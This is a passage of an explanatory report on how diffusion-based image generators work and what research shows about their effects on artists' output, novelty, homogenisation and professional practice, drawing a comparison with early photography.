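# AI-generated imagery, human creative expression and the comparison with early photography

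## What do image generators do, and what would count as a change in creative expression?

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a prompt, which can be a written description, another picture, or both. A prompt can be as short as "a fox asleep in a library, watercolour", and the picture arrives within seconds. These programs reached a wide public in 2022. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's generator alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

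Artists, audiences and economists disagree about how image generators affect human creativity. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether artists who use generators make more original work or whether illustrators lose commissions, and partly because they mean different things by "creativity". Both kinds of disagreement are easier to sort out after learning roughly how the programs work and how much of the result the user decides.

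### From noise to picture

Most of the generators that artists took up after 2022 are diffusion models. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a study of artists on an online platform, lists Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E, Imagen and Flux as examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this approach defines a process that gradually turns pictures into noise, then builds a second process that turns noise into pictures.

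Training starts with a real picture, $x_0$, to which the developers add random speckle:

$$x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\sigma_t$ its strength, which grows from zero until nothing of the picture is visible. A neural network receives the speckled picture and has to predict the noise in it. The developers added that noise themselves, so they know the right answer, and training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error

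$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. A network that can predict the noise can also subtract it, hence the name "denoiser".

Image generators remove noise in small steps because removing it all at once would produce a blur. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) points out that at high noise, the same speckled picture could have come from many different clean ones. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of them all. The program therefore starts with pure random noise, removes a little, and runs the denoiser again on the slightly cleaner result. Early steps settle the broad layout and later ones the detail. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

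Doing this pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor, with much of that time spent on detail no viewer would notice. Their method first uses an encoder to shrink each picture to a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. Reducing each side by a factor of eight, for example, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. All the noising and denoising happens on this small grid, and a decoder then turns the finished grid back into a full-size picture in one pass.

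The prompt guides the denoising. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention feeds these into several layers of the denoiser, so that each region of the emerging picture can draw on the relevant words. The denoiser learns to use prompts by training on pictures paired with captions. *Generative Models* (2026) derives formally that the prompt affects only how noise is removed, not how it is added.

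On its own that influence tends to be weak, and most systems amplify it. At each step the program makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one without, and exaggerates the difference. *Accelerating Diffusion via Hybrid Data-Pipeline Parallelism Based on Conditional Guidance Scheduling* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cfg}} = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

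When $w$ is zero, the prompt has its ordinary effect. A larger $w$ produces pictures that fit the prompt more closely but differ less from one another. This trade-off is one technical reason to expect some homogenisation, in which works by different people grow more alike, if many people type similar prompts into the same program.

Newer models often use a variant called flow matching, which blends picture and noise in changing proportions instead of adding noise to the picture. The two formulations are equivalent after rescaling. Other generators, called autoregressive models, build a picture piece by piece. Companies seldom publish which design their latest product uses.

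### What the training pictures contribute

Image generators produce pictures far from anything in their training sets, even though everything a denoiser can render of foxes, libraries or watercolour comes from those sets. The suspicion that the output is a disguised copy has some mathematical support. A denoiser that did its training task perfectly could return only pictures from the training set, because its training never pairs a noisy picture with any other clean one.

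Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the gap to two limits of convolutional networks, a common type. These networks work through small windows, and they treat every window the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Each patch of the emerging picture therefore moves towards some patch from the training set, and neighbouring patches need not come from the same original. The result is a mosaic of fragments at various scales and positions, and the number of possible mosaics is enormous. The formula they derived from these two limits closely predicted the output of purely convolutional trained networks, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match) on four standard research collections of small images.

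The claim that image generators only recombine existing pictures is therefore roughly true of those networks, at the scale of patches, but the claim that they only copy is false. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial generators. Large generators also contain attention layers, which can link distant parts of a picture. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with networks that have such layers, the match was weaker, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.77 on one of the four collections. The exact formula is also unwieldy. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) notes that it requires a sum over every patch in the training data. Whether the people who made the training pictures are owed anything is a separate question that is still disputed.

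### How a user gets more say

A text prompt controls only what it specifies. In a picture of a fox, for example, unspecified details such as the fox's posture, the angle of view and the shelves behind it come from the starting noise and the training data. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the first closed tools, which let users do little more than type a description, mostly reproduced the range of ideas already in their training pictures. Several techniques let the user make more of these decisions.

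Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of pictures, for instance an illustrator's own drawings, until its output takes on their subject or style. Low-rank adaptation, a version that needs less computing, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on. Both methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some companies publish these. The model described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) comes with downloadable weights and a base version meant for fine-tuning. Artists were training models on their own material before the present tools existed. Ferenczi's *From Innovation to Art* describes how Helena Sarin used her own watercolours, sketches and food photographs as data for a 2018 work.

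A user can also start with a sketch or photograph. In image-to-image generation, the program partly obscures the picture with noise, then removes the noise, guided by the prompt. A little noise changes the surface but keeps the composition, while a lot leaves only a hint of the original. Other tools keep one aspect of the picture fixed while the rest varies. ControlNet can preserve the pose of a stick figure, and depth-to-image tools use a depth map to preserve how near or far things are.

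The most recent method is editing by conversation, in which the user asks for a change in plain words, looks at the result and asks for another. Programs have commonly also altered things the user didn't mention. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports Google's claim that its latest model does this less often. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes a stricter remedy, in which the user brushes over an area and only the pixels inside it can change. In one of the company's examples, a single seat turns yellow in a hall of pale blue seats. The user can also draw a box where a new object should go, or give the exact code of a colour.

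These controls matter for any judgement about creativity. Someone who types one line and accepts the first result has made a handful of choices, while an artist who trains a model on her own drawings, sketches the layout and revises the picture forty times has made hundreds. Both pictures may be counted as "AI-generated" in statistics.

### The tools from 2022 to December 2026

Zhou and colleagues date the first version of Midjourney to February 2022 and call it the first mainstream text-to-image generator. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were closed, so people could use them but not inspect or modify them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, was open, and communities of users soon shared customised versions and elaborate working methods.

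Google's Nano Banana followed in August 2025 and became a craze, largely for its editing. Google released a Pro version that November and Nano Banana 2 on 26 February 2026. Google says Nano Banana 2 can keep up to five characters and fourteen objects recognisable across a series of pictures, which makes storyboards practical (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). Nano Banana 2.1 came out on 6 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search*). OpenAI released Images 2.6, with faster generation and finer editing, on 4 November. Niji 8, a model for anime-style pictures, came out on 24 November, and niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026) shows it placing a character from one drawing into the setting of another. FLUX 3.1 Image appeared on 3 December. Black Forest Labs says it makes a one-megapixel picture in about three seconds and that prices start at 1.5 cents a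 picture, so a thousand variations on an idea can cost as little as 15 dollars.

Zhou and colleagues used data from August 2021 to December 2023, and most other studies of art platforms cover similar years. The artists in these studies had much weaker tools than those on sale now.

### What researchers mean by creativity

The usual definition of a creative product is something new and valuable to somebody. Random static doesn't qualify because it is worthless, and neither does a perfect forgery, which may be valuable but isn't new. Researchers measure value through ratings, prices or the number of people who mark a work as a favourite, and novelty by how much a work differs from earlier ones. Novelty is easier to compute, so large studies tend to provide more information about it.

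The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished psychological creativity, which is having an idea that is new to oneself, from historical creativity, which is having an idea that nobody has had before. A teenager who has never heard of Dalí and paints a melting clock is creative only in the psychological sense. Generators could easily increase psychological creativity much more than historical creativity. If a million people each come up with the idea of generating an astronaut on a horse, that adds a million instances of psychological creativity and at most one of historical creativity.

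Because no study can check a picture against all of history, Zhou and colleagues use the idea frontier as a substitute, meaning the outer boundary of the subjects that a group of artists has depicted. They also turn each picture into a text description of its subject before comparing it with others, because a picture's look depends heavily on the model and settings that produced it. They therefore measure content novelty, which is how far a picture's subject matter differs from that of other pictures. Visual novelty, the difference in style and surface, needs a separate measurement and may move in the opposite direction.

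"Creative expression" could change in at least six respects: how much people make, who makes it, what it shows, how it looks, how the work is done, and what it means to maker and viewer. A change in one is weak evidence of a change in another. For example, an artist who used to publish ten pictures a month, two of them on subjects new to her circle, might now publish thirty, three of them on new subjects. She would be contributing more new ideas, but their share of her work would have halved from 20 to 10 per cent. Whether this dilution effect counts as a gain depends on whether one cares about the total number of new ideas or the chance that the next picture contains one. Her work may also have shifted from drawing to choosing among generated images, which counting her pictures would not reveal. The meaning of a picture can change even when the picture stays the same, if viewers value it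 differently once they believe that a machine made it.

### Telling the effect of a tool from everything else

Artists who start using an image generator differ from those who do not. They may be more ambitious or have more free time. Many of the studies deal with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

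Suppose that adopters, artists who have begun to publish work made with an image generator, averaged 12 pictures a month before and 20 after. Other artists on the same site went from 9 to 11. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives a gap of 9 pictures, but 3 of those were there from the start. Comparing the adopters with their own past gives a rise of 8, but the other artists' output also rose by 2. The method subtracts the second rise from the first, which gives an estimated effect of 6 pictures a month.

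The estimate holds only if the adopters would also have risen by 2 without the generator. If they started using it because they had just become professionals, and would have reached 17 anyway, the true effect is 3. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues match adopters with similar non-adopters and track the difference between the groups in each period. They find no significant difference between the groups' ranges of ideas before February 2022. This is reassuring, but two groups can stay similar for years and then diverge for some unrelated reason.

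The method also requires a comparison group that image generators don't affect, which is a particular weakness here. If a flood of generated pictures discourages the other artists, so that they reach 11 pictures instead of 12, the method counts the lost picture as a gain for the adopters and gives an estimate of 6 when the true effect is 5.

### The comparison with photography

No data exist on the long-term outcome, so many people look to photography as a precedent. Ferenczi, an art historian who manages a gallery for new media art, draws the comparison confidently. In this account, the camera divided artists, some of whom feared for traditional portraiture, but photography went on to enrich the older arts, prompt new styles and become an art in its own right, and AI art is on its way to the same acceptance. That may be correct, but it combines several claims that need testing, and each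 could be wrong independently of the others. The nineteenth-century dispute may have been about a different issue from today's. Painting may have gained from the camera while many working painters lost by it. Even if the history is accurate, it supports a forecast only if the conditions that made photography turn out well also exist now.

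## What happens to artists' output and ideas when they start using image generators?

Artists who started using image generators in 2022 and 2023 published more pictures, and viewers marked those pictures as favourites more often. On average the pictures became less distinctive in subject and style, but adopters as a group depicted subjects that were new to the online art-sharing platform they used. Most of this evidence comes from two Boston University studies of that platform. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) reported the early results. The 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which introduced the idea frontier, examined which artists were responsible for the new subjects and why.

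### Output and favourites

Zhou and Lee collected more than 4 million works by over 53,000 users, about 5,800 of whom were known adopters of image generators. *Artificial intelligence and the emergence of "generative synesthesia"* (Dolan, 2024) reports that these users adopted the tools between January 2022 and June 2023. To find adopters, Zhou and Lee searched titles and tags for words such as "Midjourney" and "AI-generated", and added anyone who had posted in the platform's communities for AI art. They counted an artist's first such post as the moment of adoption, then compared adopters with other users using difference-in-differences.

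Artists' output rose by 50 per cent, or about 7 extra works, in the month they adopted image generators. A month later the increase had doubled to about 15 extra works, which implies that the average adopter had previously published around 14 a month. Output then declined but stayed above its old level. The paper's abstract gives only a 25 per cent rise because, according to a notice from Boston University's Digital Business Institute, *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024), output roughly doubled at first and then levelled off at 25 per cent above where it started. The 25 per cent figure is the better guide to lasting change, and amounts to three or four extra works a month for someone who used to publish 14.

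Part of the initial jump may come from how the study dates adoption. A published work marks the adoption month, so that month always contains at least one, while an ordinary month can have none. In Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* (2024), about 70 per cent of the monthly counts for artists on the art site DeviantArt were zero. But this cannot explain why output stayed higher in later months, and Lin also found a large rise. Lin followed artists whose work DeviantArt had selected for its daily featured section, so they were probably more accomplished than the average user. About 11 per cent of them adopted AI, and the adopters who were already established on the site went on to publish 55 to 60 per cent more.

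Zhou and Lee measured how well a picture was received by dividing its favourites by its views two weeks after publication. Before artists adopted image generators, about 2 per cent of views led to a favourite. The rate showed no clear change for the first three months after adoption, then rose to 3 per cent by the sixth. Zhou and Lee report this in their abstract as a 50 per cent increase in value, which amounts to one more favourite per hundred views.

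It is also unclear how much of that increase reflects better pictures. The measure depends on how viewers responded to a picture, and adopters may have gained a different audience. Members of an AI art community, for instance, may give favourites to such work more readily than the artist's earlier viewers did.

Favourites were spread a little more evenly among adopters than among other artists. Zhou and Lee measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same number and 1 if one person receives them all. It was 0.794 for adopters, 0.807 for artists who never adopted and 0.824 for artists who had not adopted yet. At the usual threshold, the difference between adopters and those who had not adopted yet is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the difference between adopters and those who never adopted is not (p = 0.067). Zhou and Lee see a possible step towards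 a more democratic art world, though a coefficient near 0.8 means that a small minority still receives most of the favourites.

### Average novelty fell while the peak rose

To measure content novelty, Zhou and Lee had one AI model write a short description of each picture and another convert the description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They then calculated how far each picture's numbers were from those of all earlier works in the collection. For visual novelty, they used a model that works directly from the image and picks up style and surface appearance. The set of earlier works began with everything published before April 2022, and they added each month's pictures before measuring the next month's.

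Relative to other artists, adopters' average content novelty fell. Their peak content novelty rose, although the rise was only marginally significant in the first several months. Average and peak visual novelty both fell, so even the most visually unusual pictures became less unusual. Zhou and Lee suggest that artists relied on prompt formulas that reliably produced a certain look, and on the same publicly shared fine-tuned models.

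Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects that this research doesn't separate convergence in surface form from convergence in ideas. That is too harsh, since content and visual novelty are measured separately, though a one-line machine description records little of an artist's idea. Burtch also points out that artists have no common task, so their subjects may shift because audiences or the platform have changed. A comparison group controls for changes that affect everyone, but not for a fashion that spreads only among people who make AI art.

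Burtch's own evidence comes from programming, where surface and idea are easier to tell apart. In 61,565 submissions to 285 online coding contests between 2019 and mid-2026, the wording of the code grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the approaches to the problems did not. Burtch's explanation is that programmers tell an AI assistant which method to use but let it choose details like variable names, and only the choices they delegate converge on common defaults.

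The same explanation fits some of what happened to pictures. An artist who types in a subject and lets the program choose the light, palette and framing has delegated most of how the picture looks, and visual novelty fell across the board. The explanation fits the fall in average content novelty less well, because prompts normally specify the subject. Perhaps many adopters borrowed other people's prompts, including the subjects.

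Artists whose content became more novel after they adopted AI tended to earn more favourites per view, largely regardless of how original they had been before. Unusual visuals sometimes went with fewer favourites per view, particularly for artists whose work had been the most visually original beforehand. Zhou and Lee conclude that having ideas and selecting among results are becoming the important skills, a combination they call "generative synesthesia". But these findings are correlations, and Zhou and Lee saw only published works, so how much selecting anyone did is a guess. Zhou told Dolan that some users might be generating generic pictures indiscriminately while others built intricate workflows.

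### How to draw a boundary around ideas

The rise in peak novelty could have come from a few exceptional artists or from many people each making an occasional discovery. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023. To identify pictures that were new to the whole group, they treated the idea frontier as a geometric shape called a convex hull.

A corkboard can illustrate the idea in two dimensions. Each picture is a pin, placed from left to right by, say, how urban its subject is and from bottom to top by how fantastical it is. A rubber band stretched around all the pins snaps tight against the outermost ones. The area inside the band is the convex hull, the band is the idea frontier, and the pins at its corners are the frontier works. A new picture of a cat in a kitchen lands among thousands of similar pins and doesn't move the band, but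 a picture of a tram pulled by whales might land outside the band and stretch it.

In mathematical terms, the hull of a set of pictures $X$ with positions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ contains every weighted average of those positions:

$$\operatorname{conv}(X) = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}$$

A frontier work is a picture whose position cannot be obtained by averaging the others.

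The study compressed the 384 numbers that represented each description into five dimensions. Zhou and colleagues also added 21,384 works of fine art to every group's space at the start, so a painting of a Madonna and child would not count as original merely because nobody else on the platform had painted one.

The method can miss new combinations of familiar things, because these may fall within the range of existing work. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso, whose fusion of Western and African art was a major innovation but might not register as an extreme point. The method could also count some accidents as discoveries, because only the most extreme points set the boundary. If the captioning model misread a confusing picture and described it bizarrely, that picture could become a frontier work.

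### From a few artists to many

Adopters and matched non-adopters started at about the same level, and Midjourney's release in February 2022 did not immediately expand the adopters' frontier. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out that October, the adopters' frontier began to grow faster than the non-adopters', and it contained many more works. It grew gradually through many small extensions and few large ones.

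Frontier works also became less concentrated among the top adopters. Before the tools existed, the top tenth of adopters, ranked by the number of frontier works contributed over the whole period, accounted for nearly 35 per cent of the adopters' total. Their share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23 per cent in the last six months of 2023 as artists lower in the ranking contributed more. Among non-adopters, the top tenth's share stayed above 30 per cent throughout.

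Zhou and colleagues call the top fifth of contributors "masterminds" and the rest the "hive mind". The masterminds produced frontier works month after month, while most of the others did so sporadically, apparently by chance. Masterminds who used AI also published 4.4 times as many works as the hive mind, so their consistency may be due as much to volume as to talent.

Zhou and Lee suspect that openness explains the difference, since users could fine-tune Stable Diffusion but not Midjourney. This is plausible, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. They note that nearly all adoption happened after May 2022. For about three months after Midjourney's release, most future adopters were not yet publishing AI work, so the lack of an effect in those months is little evidence of what closed tools could do. After October, an open model became available, more artists were using generators,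 and the adopters had gained practice. The study cannot show how much each change contributed.

### More attempts, a lower rate of success

Publishing more pictures gives an artist more chances to produce something new, even if her work doesn't otherwise improve. Suppose an illustrator publishes 20 works a month, 4 of them on subjects new to the group. After she starts using a generator, she publishes 40 a month, 5 of them on new subjects. She produces one more new work a month, but the share of her output that is new falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

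The change has two parts. If she had kept her output at 20 works, the lower rate would have given her an average of 2.5 new ones, a loss of 1.5. That loss is the dilution effect. The 20 additional works, at the same lower rate, bring in another 2.5, which is the productivity effect:

$$\underbrace{(0.125 - 0.20)\times 20}_{\text{dilution: } -1.5} \;+\; \underbrace{0.125 \times 20}_{\text{productivity: } +2.5} \;=\; +1$$

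Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of split with real pictures. They randomly discarded works that adopters had published after Midjourney's release until adopters and matched non-adopters had equal numbers. This removed about 48 per cent of the adopters' works, because they had been publishing nearly twice as much as the non-adopters. Adopters had on average 2.2 per cent more frontier works than non-adopters when all works were counted, but 2.1 per cent fewer when output was equal. The difference between these two figures, 4.3 percentage points, is the productivity effect, which grew to 6.6 points by the end of 2023.

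These differences are small considering how much more the adopters published. Higher output explains part of the gap. As works accumulate, each new one is less likely to fall outside the range already covered, so any group that doubled its output could expect a smaller share of its works to do so, with or without AI. But adopters are still 2.1 per cent behind when compared at equal output. Something about how they worked with the tools, or which pictures they chose to publish, made their typical picture slightly less likely to be new.

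Zhou and colleagues also looked for a "human-AI effect", in which artist and program together find new ideas at a higher rate than the artist would alone. They found no sign of one beyond the gain from producing more work.

The averages combine artists who responded differently depending on how widely their subjects had ranged before adoption. Those who had kept to a narrow range increased their output dramatically and came up with many more new ideas as a result. Artists who had already ranged widely hardly changed how much they published and gained little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these artists may have remained as deliberate as before.

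### How much of this did the tools cause?

The artists in both studies chose whether to use AI, so a burst of enthusiasm for making art could lead someone both to try a generator and to publish more. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and concluded that such bursts did not drive their results. Both teams also repeated their analyses with synthetic controls, a method that combines non-adopters into an artificial comparison group whose past closely resembles that of the adopters. But this method can't account for a burst that begins in the month of adoption, because it wouldn't appear in the artist's past. Zhou and colleagues describe their findings only as suggestive of a causal relationship.

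Self-selection is less of a worry where people get access to a tool without choosing it. In *When everyone gets the same spark*, Vogel, Förderer and Tucker (2026) studied a YouTube feature that suggests video ideas and storylines, using differences in access between American and European creators. Access raised the number of videos by 4.1 per cent. That is far below the 25 per cent that Zhou and Lee found among artists, but YouTube creators still have to make the video themselves, whereas an image generator does most of the work of making an image.

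The effects on variety also differed. With AI assistance, creators' videos became more like their own earlier videos but no more like other people's. Total views rose by about 12 per cent, while views per video fell.

Both Boston University studies relied on artists to label their AI work. An artist who used a generator secretly would be counted in the comparison group, making the two groups look more similar than they were. Zhou and colleagues tested what would happen if up to 30 per cent of the comparison group had secretly used generators. Their conclusions held, and with 30 per cent hidden use they would have underestimated the effects by about half.

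Undisclosed AI use may have been rare at the time. Of roughly 8,000 artists in Lin's data who disclosed no AI use, only four had work with DeviantArt's automatic "Created with AI" label. But the label depends on metadata in the picture file, which can be lost when someone edits or re-saves the picture.

Disclosure is much less common where money is at stake. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction sold on Amazon. None disclosed whether it contained AI text, but detection software found some in 37 per cent of them. A study that relies on labels will also include the enthusiast who tags every picture "Midjourney" but may miss the painter who generates a background and paints over it.

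The non-adopters may not have been a stable comparison group either. Lin found that after DeviantArt launched its own generator, digital artists who avoided AI posted 21 per cent fewer works on the site, relative to makers of handmade crafts. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports a similar decline in activity on the Chinese platform Lofter. If non-adopters in the Boston University data also posted less, the estimates of the adopters' gain are too high. Hidden adopters have the opposite effect on the estimates, and nobody knows which error is larger.

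Zhou and colleagues also caution that their platform caters mainly to hobbyists. Hobbyists can publish as many pictures as they like, but professional illustrators make what clients order, so working faster may only bring them more free time or lower fees. The book market at least suggests that output can rise among people who sell their work. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 authors who continued to publish books with substantial AI text after their first, and 287 of them increased their monthly output. This figure overstates the typical effect because it leaves out authors who tried AI once and gave up. Over the same period, the number of titles with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold, so the average title earned less.

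It is also unclear whether the frontier works were good. Zhou and colleagues counted a picture as new if its subject was different enough from the rest, whether viewers liked it or found it baffling. The earlier finding that artists with more novel content tended to earn more favourites is mildly encouraging, but it concerns average novelty and is only weak evidence about the most novel pictures.

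### Newer evidence on whether works become more alike

Both datasets end by December 2023, so neither covers the stronger tools released over the next three years. Later research has mostly examined other tools or other kinds of work, and its results depend on what people were making.

*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026), the work closest to the platform studies, analysed "remix parties", events where participants build on one another's AI-generated images. During a party, the images became simpler, less novel and more alike, drifting towards favourites such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. Participants were more likely to "like" a novel image but less likely to build on it. Their choices contributed to the drift, and the AI model may have contributed too, through its training data.

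Experiments with writing show a similar loss of variety. Nguyen and Singla (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked large numbers of people to write stories and propose hypotheses with AI help. Their stories and hypotheses were better and took less effort, but became more alike as more people used the AI. *One Tool, One Taste* (2026) reports that websites built with AI are also more creative individually but less varied collectively, and *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, warns of the same trade-off.

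Burtch and Vogel and colleagues found partial exceptions in coding contests and on YouTube. A marketplace for images may be another, since AI increased variety there according to a summary published by ARF, an advertising research organisation. Coding contest leaderboards reward people for differing from their rivals, and established YouTube creators have a niche to protect, while participants in a writing experiment have no such incentive. Competition for an audience may therefore partly protect variety, although no study here tests that directly.

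Nguyen and Singla also found that variety fell less when people worked with the AI in finer steps. If this holds for pictures, the editing tools of 2026 should help artists keep their work distinct. But these tools are also fast and cheap, which makes it easy to publish many pictures without refining each one step by step.

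## How do amateurs and professionals work with the tools?

Counts of published pictures show little about how people made them, but interviews, surveys and experiments provide some evidence. Artists who take up image generators draw less and spend more time describing what they want, generating versions, choosing among them and correcting the result. How much they still draw varies greatly, and many professionals refuse to use the tools.

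### From drawing to directing

For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Eleven were professionals, in fields such as game art and commercial illustration, and six were hobbyists. They joined before image generators reached the general public, so the study did not attract only fans of the tools.

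By the end, several regularly combined hand work with generation. One painter sketches by hand, uses a program to colour the sketch, corrects the result and then refines the details. Another now generates the rough sketch he shows clients to agree on the general idea, instead of drawing it himself. A game artist used to finish one concept drawing a week, which was among the fastest rates in her company. She now makes three a day for almost the same salary.

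On a scale from 0 to 10, the painters' average attitude to using AI in creative work fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, rose to 8.1 in 2024 and fell to 7.6 in 2025. The tools had improved, but pressure also played a large part. One painter still thought in 2024 that his own drawings looked better, but felt he had to use AI because his colleagues already did. The averages need some caution because four of the 17 painters had dropped out by 2024, and if they disliked AI more than the others did, their departure raised the average. Meng and colleagues also quote a 2025 remark from a painter who, according to their own table, left after 2022.

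Selecting images was part of the craft from the start. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes two kinds of selection: choosing among the images a prompt produces and choosing which of them belong in a portfolio. For *The Prompt Artists* (2023), researchers interviewed 11 prominent users who treated the generator as an artistic medium. These artists prized originality, and some ran image searches to check that nobody had made the same picture before. In interviews for Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, some professionals said that once they have an idea, they ask an AI for ideas and start over if it produces theirs, which makes the generator a way to detect clichés.

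Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026) reports that the American creative professionals it surveyed spend an average of 19 hours a week prompting and generating with AI. Adobe sells image generators, so it has an interest in a high figure.

### How many professionals use them?

Surveys give answers from about 12 per cent to more than 90, depending on whom they ask and what they count.

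The low figure comes from *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a survey of 378 professional visual artists conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Most had to prove their profession with a portfolio or similar evidence. Of the 378, 88 per cent never used image generators in their work, and 99 per cent disliked generative AI. But the first author, an illustrator, recruited most of them through social media contacts, and the invitation described the survey as being about AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. The true share of users among professional artists is probably higher than 12 per cent, but how much higher is unknown.

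Adobe's surveys lean the other way. Respondents to Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026) used AI on more than 40 per cent of their projects, and nearly nine in ten said it had improved their work. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) groups people by attitude. Of the "AI Champions", who make up a quarter of the total, 47 per cent use AI every day, compared with 4 per cent of the "Deliberate Skeptics". Graphic designers seem to be split. They make up much of the sceptical group, but 41 per cent of them use AI daily, the highest share among the professions Adobe compared.

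Photographers report some of the highest rates of AI use. According to PetaPixel's *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (2026), only 4 per cent of the working photographers surveyed by the software company VSCO had never used AI tools. Gavilan, in *VSCO Survey Shows 83% of Photographers Now Use AI in Their Workflow*, puts current use at 83 per cent. However, VSCO asked about AI tools of any kind, and photographers mostly use them for tasks other than generating images. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, reports a poll of 363 photographers by Retouch4me, which makes retouching software. The respondents mainly used AI for tedious tasks rather than creative editing, even though the poll included only people who already used AI or were open to it.

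The results of broader surveys differ just as much. QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Use of GenAI*, an undated survey of creative workers, found that 31 per cent had used any form of AI in their work. Dezeen reports another survey in which 94 per cent of creatives, but only 52 per cent of designers, used AI somewhere in their process.

Professionals' use of AI also varies with the kind of job. Among the 16 professionals in *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026), seven of the 11 illustrators made practically no AI-assisted work, while all five concept artists made some. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense. Concept artists draw characters and settings that a film or game team will develop further, whereas an illustrator's picture is usually the finished product.

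Bosses and clients often decide whether professionals use AI. About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had superiors or clients who encouraged it, about a third had superiors or clients who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers who wanted faster work, and discouragement mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator said that publishers strictly forbade AI while advertisers were more relaxed.

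Artists who refuse to use the tools still have to deal with them at work. Some receive generated pictures from clients and have to develop them further. Others turn off the AI features in their software one by one. One artist who uses no AI now records their process for most pieces, as proof in case someone accuses them of using it.

### Does a trained eye help?

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a professional's training still matters when a generator does the drawing. In the study, 50 professional artists, active for 22 years on average, and 49 laypeople with similar education used the same image tool, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo.

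Each participant saw eight pictures, one at a time. For the first four, they wrote a prompt to reproduce the picture as closely as possible. For the other four, they tried to produce a picture as different as possible, but the prompt had to begin with fixed words from the original's description, such as "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper". They had two minutes to write each prompt, with a limit of 30 words, and then picked the best of four results. To compare pictures, the researchers converted them into numbers, as the platform studies did, and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls as pictures become less alike.

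The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies were 0.03 closer to the originals, on a scale where a typical copy scored about 0.9, and their attempts at something different were 0.02 further away. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the copying task and 1 per cent in the other. Previous experience with AI made no reliable difference.

Artists were no better at choosing among the four results, but the four were usually too alike for the choice to matter much. The experiment also allowed only one attempt per picture. A working artist would see what was wrong with the result and try again, and a trained eye may well help most at that stage.

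Eisenmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write prompts for the same generator. GPT-4o matched the artists at copying and on average beat them at producing something different, though people made the best individual pictures in both tasks. Its pictures were less varied than the artists'. The experiment used a model to measure only how far a picture was from the original, so a dull picture could score well on difference.

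### Staying close to the first picture

People who see an example before they start designing tend to reuse parts of it, often without noticing. Psychologists call this design fixation. Many designers hoped image generators would help them avoid it by showing them things they would never have thought of.

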